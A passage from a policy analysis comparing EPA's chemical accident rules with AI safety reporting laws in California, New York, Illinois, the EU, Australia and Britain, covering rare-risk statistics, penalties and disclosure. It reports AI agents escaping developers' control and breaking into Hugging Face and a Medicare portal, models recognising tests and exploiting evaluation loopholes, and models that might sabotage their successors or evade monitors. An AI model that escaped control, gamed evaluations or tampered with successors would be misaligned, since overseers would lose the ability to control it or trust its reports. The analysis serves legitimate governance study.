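The most detailed study of the early years is by Kleindorfer and colleagues, who worked with EPA and included some of its staff. They compared two rounds of filings from the same 10,446 plants. The first round, in 1999 and 2000, mostly covered accidents from before the plants had to comply. The second, in 2004 and 2005, covered accidents from the following five years.

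The rate of reported accidents fell significantly, even though the plants held more hazardous material relative to the program's thresholds. But accidents that caused harm outside the plant did not become less common, and the severity of accidents did not change significantly. Most of the improvement came from fewer reported injuries to employees and contractors. Plants may have made work safer, for example by moving staff away from dangerous equipment. They may also have changed which injuries they reported, and the researchers thought this could explain some or all of the fall.

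The researchers concluded that the government's original estimates of the program's benefits had been "very optimistic".

The number of plants filing also fell, from 15,145 in the first round to 12,065 in the second. Many had reduced their stocks below the reporting threshold or switched to safer substances, such as alternatives to chlorine gas for treating water. These changes, if real, may be one of the program's main successes, but the comparison of accident rates would miss them because it included only plants that stayed in the program. However, some of the drop may have come from plants that should have filed but didn't.

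Two peer-reviewed papers from the same research project could not show whether the program worked, because they relied on accidents that mostly happened before it took effect. Kleindorfer, Belke and colleagues (2003), in *Accident Epidemiology and the U.S. Chemical Industry*, described the first filings. *Drivers of accident preparedness and safety* looked for plant characteristics associated with more frequent or more severe accidents.

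More recent figures look better. According to EPA, reported accidents fell from 147 at 12,396 plants in 2014 (about 12 per 1,000 plants) to 81 at 11,510 plants in 2023 (about seven per 1,000). The rates are approximate because EPA elsewhere gives the same two totals for only the plants with the strictest requirements. The program changed little in practice during those years, so something else may have caused much of the fall.

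### Why the cause is hard to isolate

The program applied to all plants above the thresholds at about the same time, so there was no similar group of unregulated plants to compare them with. Many of these plants were already following the 1992 worker-safety rules, and they also had insurers, lawsuits and new technology to consider.

Comparing inspected plants with uninspected ones doesn't solve the problem either. EPA deliberately sends more inspectors to dangerous plants, so inspected plants could have more accidents even if inspections work. The consultants EPA hired in 2013 concluded that its data could not yet support a proper evaluation. EPA aimed to inspect about 5% of plants a year, so visiting each plant once would take about 20 years. Very few plants had been inspected a second time, which would be the best way to see whether they had changed anything.

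The inspection records were also weak. EPA had found that some inspectors judged plants by whether documents existed or were complete rather than by the plants' actual condition. Early inspections of fish processors under US food safety rules had much the same problem. The consultants recommended inspecting a small but statistically adequate group of plants more often and tracking the results.

Serious accidents are rare, which makes it harder to tell whether a rule prevents them. New Jersey requires plants to consider safer technology, so in 2019 EPA compared the state's accident rate with the national rate, found no advantage, and used the result to justify repealing a similar federal requirement. In 2022 EPA changed its mind about the comparison because New Jersey had only zero to two accidents a year in the relevant industries.

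Suppose a state averages one accident a year and a new rule halves that rate. Even with 20 years of records from before the rule and 20 years from after it, researchers would have less than a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A rule could therefore prevent many deaths without causing a clear change in the accident figures.

### The explosion at West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, a fire at a fertiliser business in the town of West, Texas, set off a store of ammonium nitrate. The explosion killed 15 people, most of them emergency responders.

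The business had filed a risk management plan because it also stored anhydrous ammonia, a toxic gas on EPA's list. Ammonium nitrate was not on the list, so the plan's worst case was an ammonia leak. Even if the plan was accurate about everything it had to cover, it could therefore omit the ammonium nitrate that destroyed the site.

The general duty clause is meant to fill such gaps, because it also covers extremely hazardous substances that aren't listed. But it doesn't require a plant to file a worst-case estimate for them, so EPA would usually have to find out about the danger some other way, and it can inspect only a small share of plants each year.

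A few months after the explosion, President Barack Obama ordered a review of chemical safety, which led to new rules in 2017. Neither those rules nor the later amendments added ammonium nitrate to the list. The changes proposed in 2026 also would not address accidental releases of unlisted substances, according to the White House budget office (OMB). Listing ammonium nitrate would impose costs on thousands of farm suppliers, but the list is not keeping up with the evidence if it still omits a known explosive more than 13 years after such an accident.

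### The 2024 amendments and outside audits

Plants with the two stricter levels of requirements have had to audit their own compliance every three years since the program began. In 2017 EPA issued a rule requiring plants to hire an outside auditor after an accident. EPA repealed that requirement in 2019, before it took effect, and restored it in 2024. Unlike Illinois's annual audits of AI developers, these outside audits would generally follow a reportable accident, although officials could also order one because of dangerous conditions at a plant.

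The 2024 amendments also required refineries and chemical manufacturers to consider safer technology. About 660 plants thought to pose greater risks had to adopt at least one practicable safeguard. This was by far the most expensive requirement, at about US$169 million a year. The outside audits would cost up to US$7.5 million a year, or about 3% of the total cost of the amendments.

After the change of president, EPA decided to reconsider the rule. Its February 2026 proposal would repeal the duty to adopt safeguards and require studies of safer technology only for new processes. It would also either abolish the requirement for outside audits or keep it only for plants with two accidents in five years, and for only ten years, while EPA collects data on whether the audits help.

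EPA argues that most plants already manage their risks well, noting that about 72% of those that would have to adopt safeguards had no reportable accident between 2019 and 2023. This is weak evidence that they can prevent disasters, because a plant that is badly prepared for an explosion that might happen once in 50 years can still go five years without an accident.

EPA also points out that 65% of the plants that had an accident between 2004 and 2013 did not have another within ten years. The other 35% did, whereas only about 6% of all plants had any accident between 2014 and 2023. A plant that has had one accident therefore seems far more likely than average to have another, which is a good reason to send in an auditor. EPA's stronger argument is that nobody has measured whether outside audits prevent accidents, though the second option would at least produce some evidence.

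The 2024 requirements on audits and safeguards are due to apply from 10 May 2027, according to Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*. EPA has proposed revisions to its Risk Management Program regulations, and in August the law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule by the end of 2026 (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*, 2026). OMB's regulatory agenda lists the revisions as a proposed rule.

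### What chemical regulators have that AI regulators lack

Scientists know how much chlorine is dangerous to breathe and can estimate how it spreads. No comparable method converts an AI model's score on a virology test into an expected number of deaths.

A chlorine tank stays in one place, so a plant can count its neighbours and the fire service can plan a route. But someone can copy an AI model's weights to another country within hours, and the people the model harms may live far from its developer.

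An inspector at a chemical plant can measure the thickness of a pipe or test a valve. AI evaluators can test how a model behaves, but they can't tell from its weights what it would do in every situation.

EPA has three decades of accident reports, most of them about events far smaller than Bhopal, and has used them to identify the industries and plants with the most accidents. AI regulators have only a few publicly confirmed incidents to study, such as the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, and these involved models that developers may soon replace. Even with its longer record, EPA has not been able to show how many accidents its program prevented.

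## Where reporting duties fit catastrophic risks

The chemical rules, the Australian schemes, the American state laws and the EU's AI Act all make companies report on their own safety, but they differ on the five questions about duties, triggers, recipients, checks and penalties. The table describes them as of early December 2026, when New York's and Illinois's laws and Australia's duty of care had passed but not taken effect, and the Australian AI Standards were only a plan. The entries for the duty of care are based on the September draft.

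| Rules | Duties | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Who checks it | What the state can penalise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's expectations | Safety expectations | A notice or information request | eSafety, which publishes summaries | eSafety's staff, mostly from written answers | Failure to answer a notice |
| Australia's code for companion chatbots | Enforceable duties that depend on the level of risk | A significant change in risk; a standing duty to explain safeguards | eSafety and the public | eSafety's staff | A missing risk assessment; weak safeguards |
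| Australia's duty of care | An enforceable duty, including risk assessment | A notice, a request or a publication order | eSafety; the public, if eSafety orders it | eSafety's staff, who can test services; approved researchers | Failure to answer; a missing assessment; weak safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | Write and follow a safety framework | A new model, an incident or a fixed date | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | Nobody routinely | A missing or false report; a broken framework |
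| New York's RAISE Act | As in California, plus registration | As in California | The public and a supervisory office | The supervisory office, with unclear powers | As in California, plus failure to register |
| Illinois's SB 315 | As in California, plus registration and an annual audit | As in California, plus the audit | The public, the emergency agency and the attorney general | An outside auditor, from 2028 | As in California, plus a skipped audit |
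| EU AI Act | Enforceable duties to test models, reduce risks and prevent theft | A new model, an incident or a request | The Commission; the public may get a summary | The Commission and its experts, who can test models | Weak safeguards; a missing or false answer; refusal of access |
| Planned Australian AI Standards | Six obligations, including managing serious risks | An incident; a duty to publish a framework | The government and the public | The AI Safety Institute | Undecided |
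| US chemical accident rules | A general duty of safety; a risk management plan | An accident, or five years since the last filing | EPA; the public, with restrictions | EPA's inspectors; the plant's own audits | A missing plan; poor prevention; an unsafe plant |

All these rules make a company put its safety measures in writing, and they differ mainly in the last two columns. Under Australia's expectations, a company with weak safeguards risks only damage to its reputation. The three American states can penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework. The EU, Australia's code and duty of care, and the chemical rules let a regulator penalise weak safeguards whatever the company had promised.

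Larger risks don't always face tougher rules. An Australian company can face a penalty if it does too little to stop its companion chatbot from sending sexual messages to children, while an American developer whose model could contribute to mass deaths is mostly held to its own promises. Legislators may find it easier to decide what a chatbot should do when a child mentions suicide than how much skill in virology makes a model too dangerous.

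### Four differences from harmful content

Outsiders can often see content-based failures. A parent can find harmful messages on a child's phone, and Reuters tested popular chatbots by asking them for restricted material. So a company that lies to a regulator about such failures could well be exposed.

Nobody can safely test whether a model would enable someone to release a virus, and developers are often unsure. In 2025, several added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The report also describes models more often distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability may escape notice before release. A developer can therefore file an honest report that is wrong. Cyberattacks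 fall somewhere in between, since Hugging Face noticed the break-in to its systems but Services Australia did not notice the one at the Medicare portal.

The second difference is that regulators and companies can learn from early cases of harm to children, even when that harm is permanent, and protect other children. Australia's periodic notices relied on this by giving companies six months to improve before they had to answer again. Stelling and colleagues point out that older high-risk industries also developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, and that an irreversible or global disaster would leave no such opportunity.

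For harms that could be widespread and hard to reverse, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors come mostly from Chinese companies and universities, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment, setting thresholds in advance, and keeping the means to shut a system down. A transparency report can record whether a developer took those steps, but it can't make up for their absence once a disaster has begun.

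Catastrophic risks can also arise before a model has any customers. A companion chatbot harms children only when they can use it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal were running in OpenAI's tests and internal work. A report due at release would have come too late for both incidents.

The danger may pass from one model to the next. Developers increasingly use their models to write code, produce training data and run safety tests. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model with harmful aims could distort safety research, plant flaws in code or corrupt the data that trains its successor. The developer might then report carefully on the successor without knowing that the earlier model had tampered with it. The American laws require summaries of risks from internal use, but by default only every three months.

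The last difference is that disclosure may help attackers. Publishing that Chai had 6.5 safety staff gave nobody a way to attack Chai, but a detailed account of how a developer guards its model weights, or of which requests its filters miss, could be very useful to a thief or a terrorist. The difference is partly one of degree, since an Australian court kept X's answers confidential so that offenders could not learn how the company detected abuse material. Charnock and colleagues think misaligned models might also use such details to evade their developers' safeguards.

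Under the proposal, only regulators and trusted outsiders would see the sensitive details. That weakens the pressure publicity puts on developers, and it works only if someone with enough skill and authority reads the confidential version.

Reports can still be useful for catastrophic risk because outsiders can see so little that a compelled report may be the government's only source of information. But Australia's expectations relied on publicity and on having a second chance after a failure, and a legislature can't count on either when the risk is a rare disaster.

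### What ten years without a disaster would prove

Suppose five frontier developers operate for ten years and none of their models causes a disaster. That record of 50 developer-years is still consistent with a high level of risk.

Let *p* be the chance that one developer causes a disaster in one year. If *p* is the same every year and developer-years are independent, the chance of 50 developer-years without a disaster is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is 5.8%, so 5.8% is the 95% upper bound on *p*. A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of observations, gives 3/50, or 6%.

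With five developers, a risk of 6% per developer each year would mean a disaster about every three years on average. The clean record only just makes such a high risk implausible, and it is even weaker evidence against smaller risks. If the true risk were 1% a year, the five developers would still have a 61% chance of getting through the decade without a disaster. If it were 0.1%, their chance would be 95%. Ten clean years therefore do little to distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. To bring the upper bound down to 0.1%, the five developers would need about 600 years without a disaster.

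Both assumptions probably make the record look more informative than it is. The risk is unlikely to stay constant, because developers keep replacing their models with more capable ones, and a safe decade with weaker models is little evidence that the newer ones are safe. The developers are also not independent, since they use similar methods and could share the same undetected flaw. In the extreme case, if all five would succeed or fail together, there are only ten observations and the upper bound rises to about 26%.

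Even a very low bound would not show that the safeguards had worked. The models might have been incapable of causing a disaster, or nobody might have tried to misuse them. American chemical plants have a far longer record, and researchers still struggled to separate the effect of the rules from other causes.

Near misses provide more data than catastrophes because they happen more often. According to California's lawsuit, OpenAI counted more than 80 cases in which agents it was testing escaped its control. A regulator could see within a year whether such a number was rising or falling, and could learn which safeguards had failed and how.

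Turning the count into a probability of disaster would be much harder. If one escape in 10,000 became catastrophic, 80 escapes would carry a total risk of about 0.8%. If the figure were one in 100, the risk would be about 55%. Nobody knows which is closer. The count also depends on how hard a developer looks, so a company that improves its monitoring may appear to have become more dangerous. Regulators should probably use near misses to find faults, not to rank developers.

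The World Internet Conference examined public information on 24 countries up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Tests can produce larger samples still. If testers make 3,000 varied attempts to obtain help with a weapon and all fail, the same shortcut puts the upper bound on the success rate at 0.1%. But at that rate, a million real attempts could produce 1,000 successes. The bound also applies only to attempts like those in the test, and real attackers may be more patient or inventive. A model that recognises the test may also behave better than it would in real use.

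### Maximum penalties for one developer

Because a clean record proves little, a regulator has to penalise missing or weak safeguards before a disaster happens. The maximum penalties for such failures vary widely. The table applies three of them to a hypothetical developer with annual revenue of US$20 billion, all of which counts as turnover.

| Maximum penalty | Amount | Share of annual revenue | Time the developer takes to earn it |
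|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, per violation | US$1 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| EU AI Act | US$600 million | 3% | 11 days |
| Australia's duty of care | US$1 billion | 5% | 18 days |

Suppose an outside safety test would delay a developer's next model by a week and cost it US$50 million in sales. If the developer had promised the test in its framework, skipping it could bring a US$1 million penalty in California. Even if the attorney general were certain to find out and win, the developer would save US$49 million. The penalty could match the lost sales only if a court counted at least 50 separate violations.

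Under the EU's rules, a developer that expected the maximum fine would save money by running the test if skipping it carried more than about an 8% chance of a fine. At the Australian maximum, the threshold is 5%. Actual fines may be far below the maximum, in which case the chance of a fine would have to be higher to deter the developer. The Australian duty covers catastrophic risks only in part, so it might not apply to this test. The calculation also leaves out lawsuits, lost customers and employees who would refuse to take part, any of which might matter more to a developer than California's fine.

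No fine in the table would make a developer bear the full cost of a disaster. The largest fine only equals California's US$1 billion threshold for catastrophic property damage, and a disaster could cost many times more than the developer is worth. The EU's fines are more useful for prevention because the Commission can impose them for poor testing or security before anyone is harmed.

### What developers disclose

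Penalties for breaking a safety framework also depend on what the framework promises. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks and found a median of only 18%. They recorded quotations, reasons and suggested improvements for each of their 780 individual scores, so a company can check how they reached its result.

The results by subject are more useful to a legislator than the overall score. The "peer ceiling" is the score a developer would get if it matched the best competitor on each criterion.

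| Subject | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance: who decides, and who checks the decision | 20% | 75% |
| Treatment: safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Identification: finding and modelling risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysis: setting limits and measuring risk against them | 17% | 39% |

Governance is the area where companies could improve most by copying each other, perhaps because other industries already have well-developed methods for it. A law could reasonably demand detailed governance commitments now. Analysis is harder, since even a company that adopted every competitor's best practice would score only 39% on it. Stelling and colleagues suggest that some of the necessary methods may not exist yet, in which case a stricter reporting rule would not produce reliable measurements.

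Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. This is a serious weakness in a system that relies on developers to find hazards that regulators would miss. The frameworks also offered little protection against losing control of a model, usually describing research plans instead of safeguards. Several companies judged their risks partly by comparison with competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards.

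Some frameworks became vaguer or weaker when revised, without a clear explanation. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish and justify material changes. But Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as violating a framework remains legally unclear, and vague promises make that harder to settle.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index comes closer to measuring practice because it scores the information developers publish, but its 2024 scores on risk were also low. Both evaluations came before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show whether the new laws have improved disclosure.

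Charnock and colleagues did not score anybody. They drew up a list of what developers should disclose about models that do sensitive internal work, including models that the public can also use. It covers four subjects:

- **Capabilities:** how internal models differ from public ones, how they score on tests of AI research skill, and what share of the company's internal computing they use.
- **Use:** which tasks they perform, how long they work without human direction, and how much of their work an expert reviews.
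- **Safeguards:** how the company monitors them, and whether it has tested if a model can consistently fool the monitors.
- **Governance:** which uses the company prohibits, who has access, and what it does when a model behaves worryingly.

Developers already disclose some of this information voluntarily. Anthropic reported that its staff were on average four times as productive with its Mythos Preview model, and OpenAI said its researchers used its coding system Codex to monitor and debug a training run. Outsiders can learn from such statements that models matter to AI research, but not how closely anyone supervises those models.

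Charnock and colleagues accept that full publication could do harm. If a developer revealed that it was moving much of its computing power to internal research, competitors might feel they had to do the same. They therefore suggest delaying the publication of some details. They also propose updating test scores after each major internal change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Their proposal comes from a workshop paper, and nobody has yet shown that regulators could use so much information well.

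### The case for transparency first

The best argument for starting with disclosure is that governments don't know enough to write good safety standards. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, governments that act too soon may entrench rules that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious danger. SB 53 is meant to avoid both problems by having developers, which have most of the expertise, choose their own methods and disclose the evidence. Officials then use that evidence to check developers' claims and design later rules.

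This approach suits the problems Stelling and colleagues found. If no one can yet measure a risk reliably, a fixed limit might block a harmless model or allow a dangerous one. Under disclosure rules, developers can try different methods and others can compare them. A mistaken disclosure rule also does less harm than a mistaken safety standard.

SB 53's weak point is verification. Ziosi and her co-authors say the Act empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim, but it gives no agency a general power to do so. They accept that California needs a stronger system of evaluation and better information on serious incidents, and that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They therefore disagree with supporters of stronger powers mostly about timing.

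### The case for powers to verify and stop

A committee of 11 British MPs from three parties reached a more demanding conclusion in *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 18 November 2026). Britain has a respected AI Security Institute (AISI) but no law on frontier AI safety, so the institute relies on developers' cooperation to test models. The committee objected that cooperation does not guarantee access before a model's release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

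It identified ten gaps in British safeguards. Comparing them with what a reporting duty can do gives a fair idea of the duty's limits.

| Gap identified by the committee | Could a reporting duty close it? |
|---|---|
| No definition of the harms and level of risk that society will accept | No |
| No legal power to gain access to models | No |
| No independent verification of safety claims | No, but reports supply claims to verify |
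| Too little control over training, internal use and containment | Partly, by revealing what developers do |
| No requirement for safety evidence before release | Partly, but officials could not reject poor evidence |
| No mandatory incident reports | Yes |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | No |
| Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | No |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Partly, by helping victims prove a claim |
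| Too little protection for whistleblowers | No, though whistleblowers can expose false reports |

A reporting duty would fully close only one of the ten. The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from the institute. According to the technology law society SCL, the regulator could require independent verification, pause risky training and tests, delay or ban a release, and suspend a service. Ministers would use the institute's technical evidence to decide how much risk is acceptable.

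Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the MPs heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their models meet them. Former employees described commercial pressure and contracts that discouraged them from raising concerns. A disclosure law would let the public see how companies' thresholds differ, but would leave the companies to decide which threshold was right.

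Supporters of starting with transparency can reply that the first item on the committee's list is their strongest argument. If nobody has defined an unacceptable risk, a regulator with the power to stop a model has no clear test for when to use that power. It might never act, or act against whichever company is in the news.

The committee's side has a good answer to this. Deciding how much risk to accept is a political choice, and ministers still have to make it however many reports they receive. Until they do, each developer decides how much risk to accept on everyone else's behalf. Waiting for experience won't settle the matter either, since even ten years without a disaster would leave the risk very uncertain.

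A temporary stop also requires less certainty than a permanent standard. Three days without any sales would cost the invented developer about US$164 million. Ignoring its customers' losses, the stop would be worthwhile if it prevented a US$1 billion disaster that had at least a 16% chance of happening, or a US$100 billion disaster that had at least a 0.16% chance. Officials would still have to estimate the chance, and a bad estimate could shut down a system that hospitals or businesses relied on. But they could correct a mistaken three-day stop afterwards, unlike a pandemic.

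### Moves beyond disclosure

California is considering both kinds of power. Newsom ordered his review after individuals apparently tried to create biological weapons with AI, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), and after agents worked to defeat developers' security. The review recommended baseline standards, an emergency shutdown power and a state power to limit *recursive self-improvement*, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also lists independent tests at every stage of training, development and deployment.

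The details address some objections to giving officials the power to order a stop. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the immediate danger had passed, according to UA.News. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order and update its safety guidance. Licensed evaluators would give the state their unredacted findings, providing a check that SB 53 lacks.

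The review also addressed auditors' dependence on the companies they audit. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers. The review suggested that the state could consider assigning auditors to developers. It proposed licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those that lost their independence or expertise.

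Some of the pressure for stronger law now comes from Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that the size of AI's risks depends on how companies build it and how societies govern it. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), his proposals include safety thresholds, government authority to block unsafe models, and risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally. He also suggested a possible 60-to-90-day wait before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor.

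Anthropic might benefit from rules that it already follows and its competitors don't, so Amodei's support doesn't show that the rules are well designed. It does weaken the claim that such powers would make frontier development impossible. Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Critics thought the plan was too weak. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants a permanent ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control", while Amodei considers even a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

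Much of the disagreement over timing is about how fast AI will advance. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, argued that full recursive self-improvement might become possible by the summer of 2027, and that controls must therefore be in place within three to nine months. On that timetable, a plan to collect several years of reports before writing standards would fail completely. Illinois's first audits might not appear until late 2028. If the forecast is a decade too early, a hurried law could lock in poor tests before researchers develop better ones. A legislature could limit that danger by making its first standards temporary, so that it had to review them against the evidence from reports.

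Britain's government has so far emphasised cooperation. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risk. He also asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with evaluations. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought this kind of voluntary arrangement inadequate. An international agreement could, however, cover developers that a British statute could not. The committee acknowledged that firms in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models.

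The power to stop an AI system would also depend on prompt reports. During the attack on Hugging Face, officials with full authority to halt OpenAI's agents would not have known they needed to, because OpenAI didn't know either. To act in time, they would have needed OpenAI to monitor its own tests properly and to report the escape within hours, before anyone had established how serious it was.
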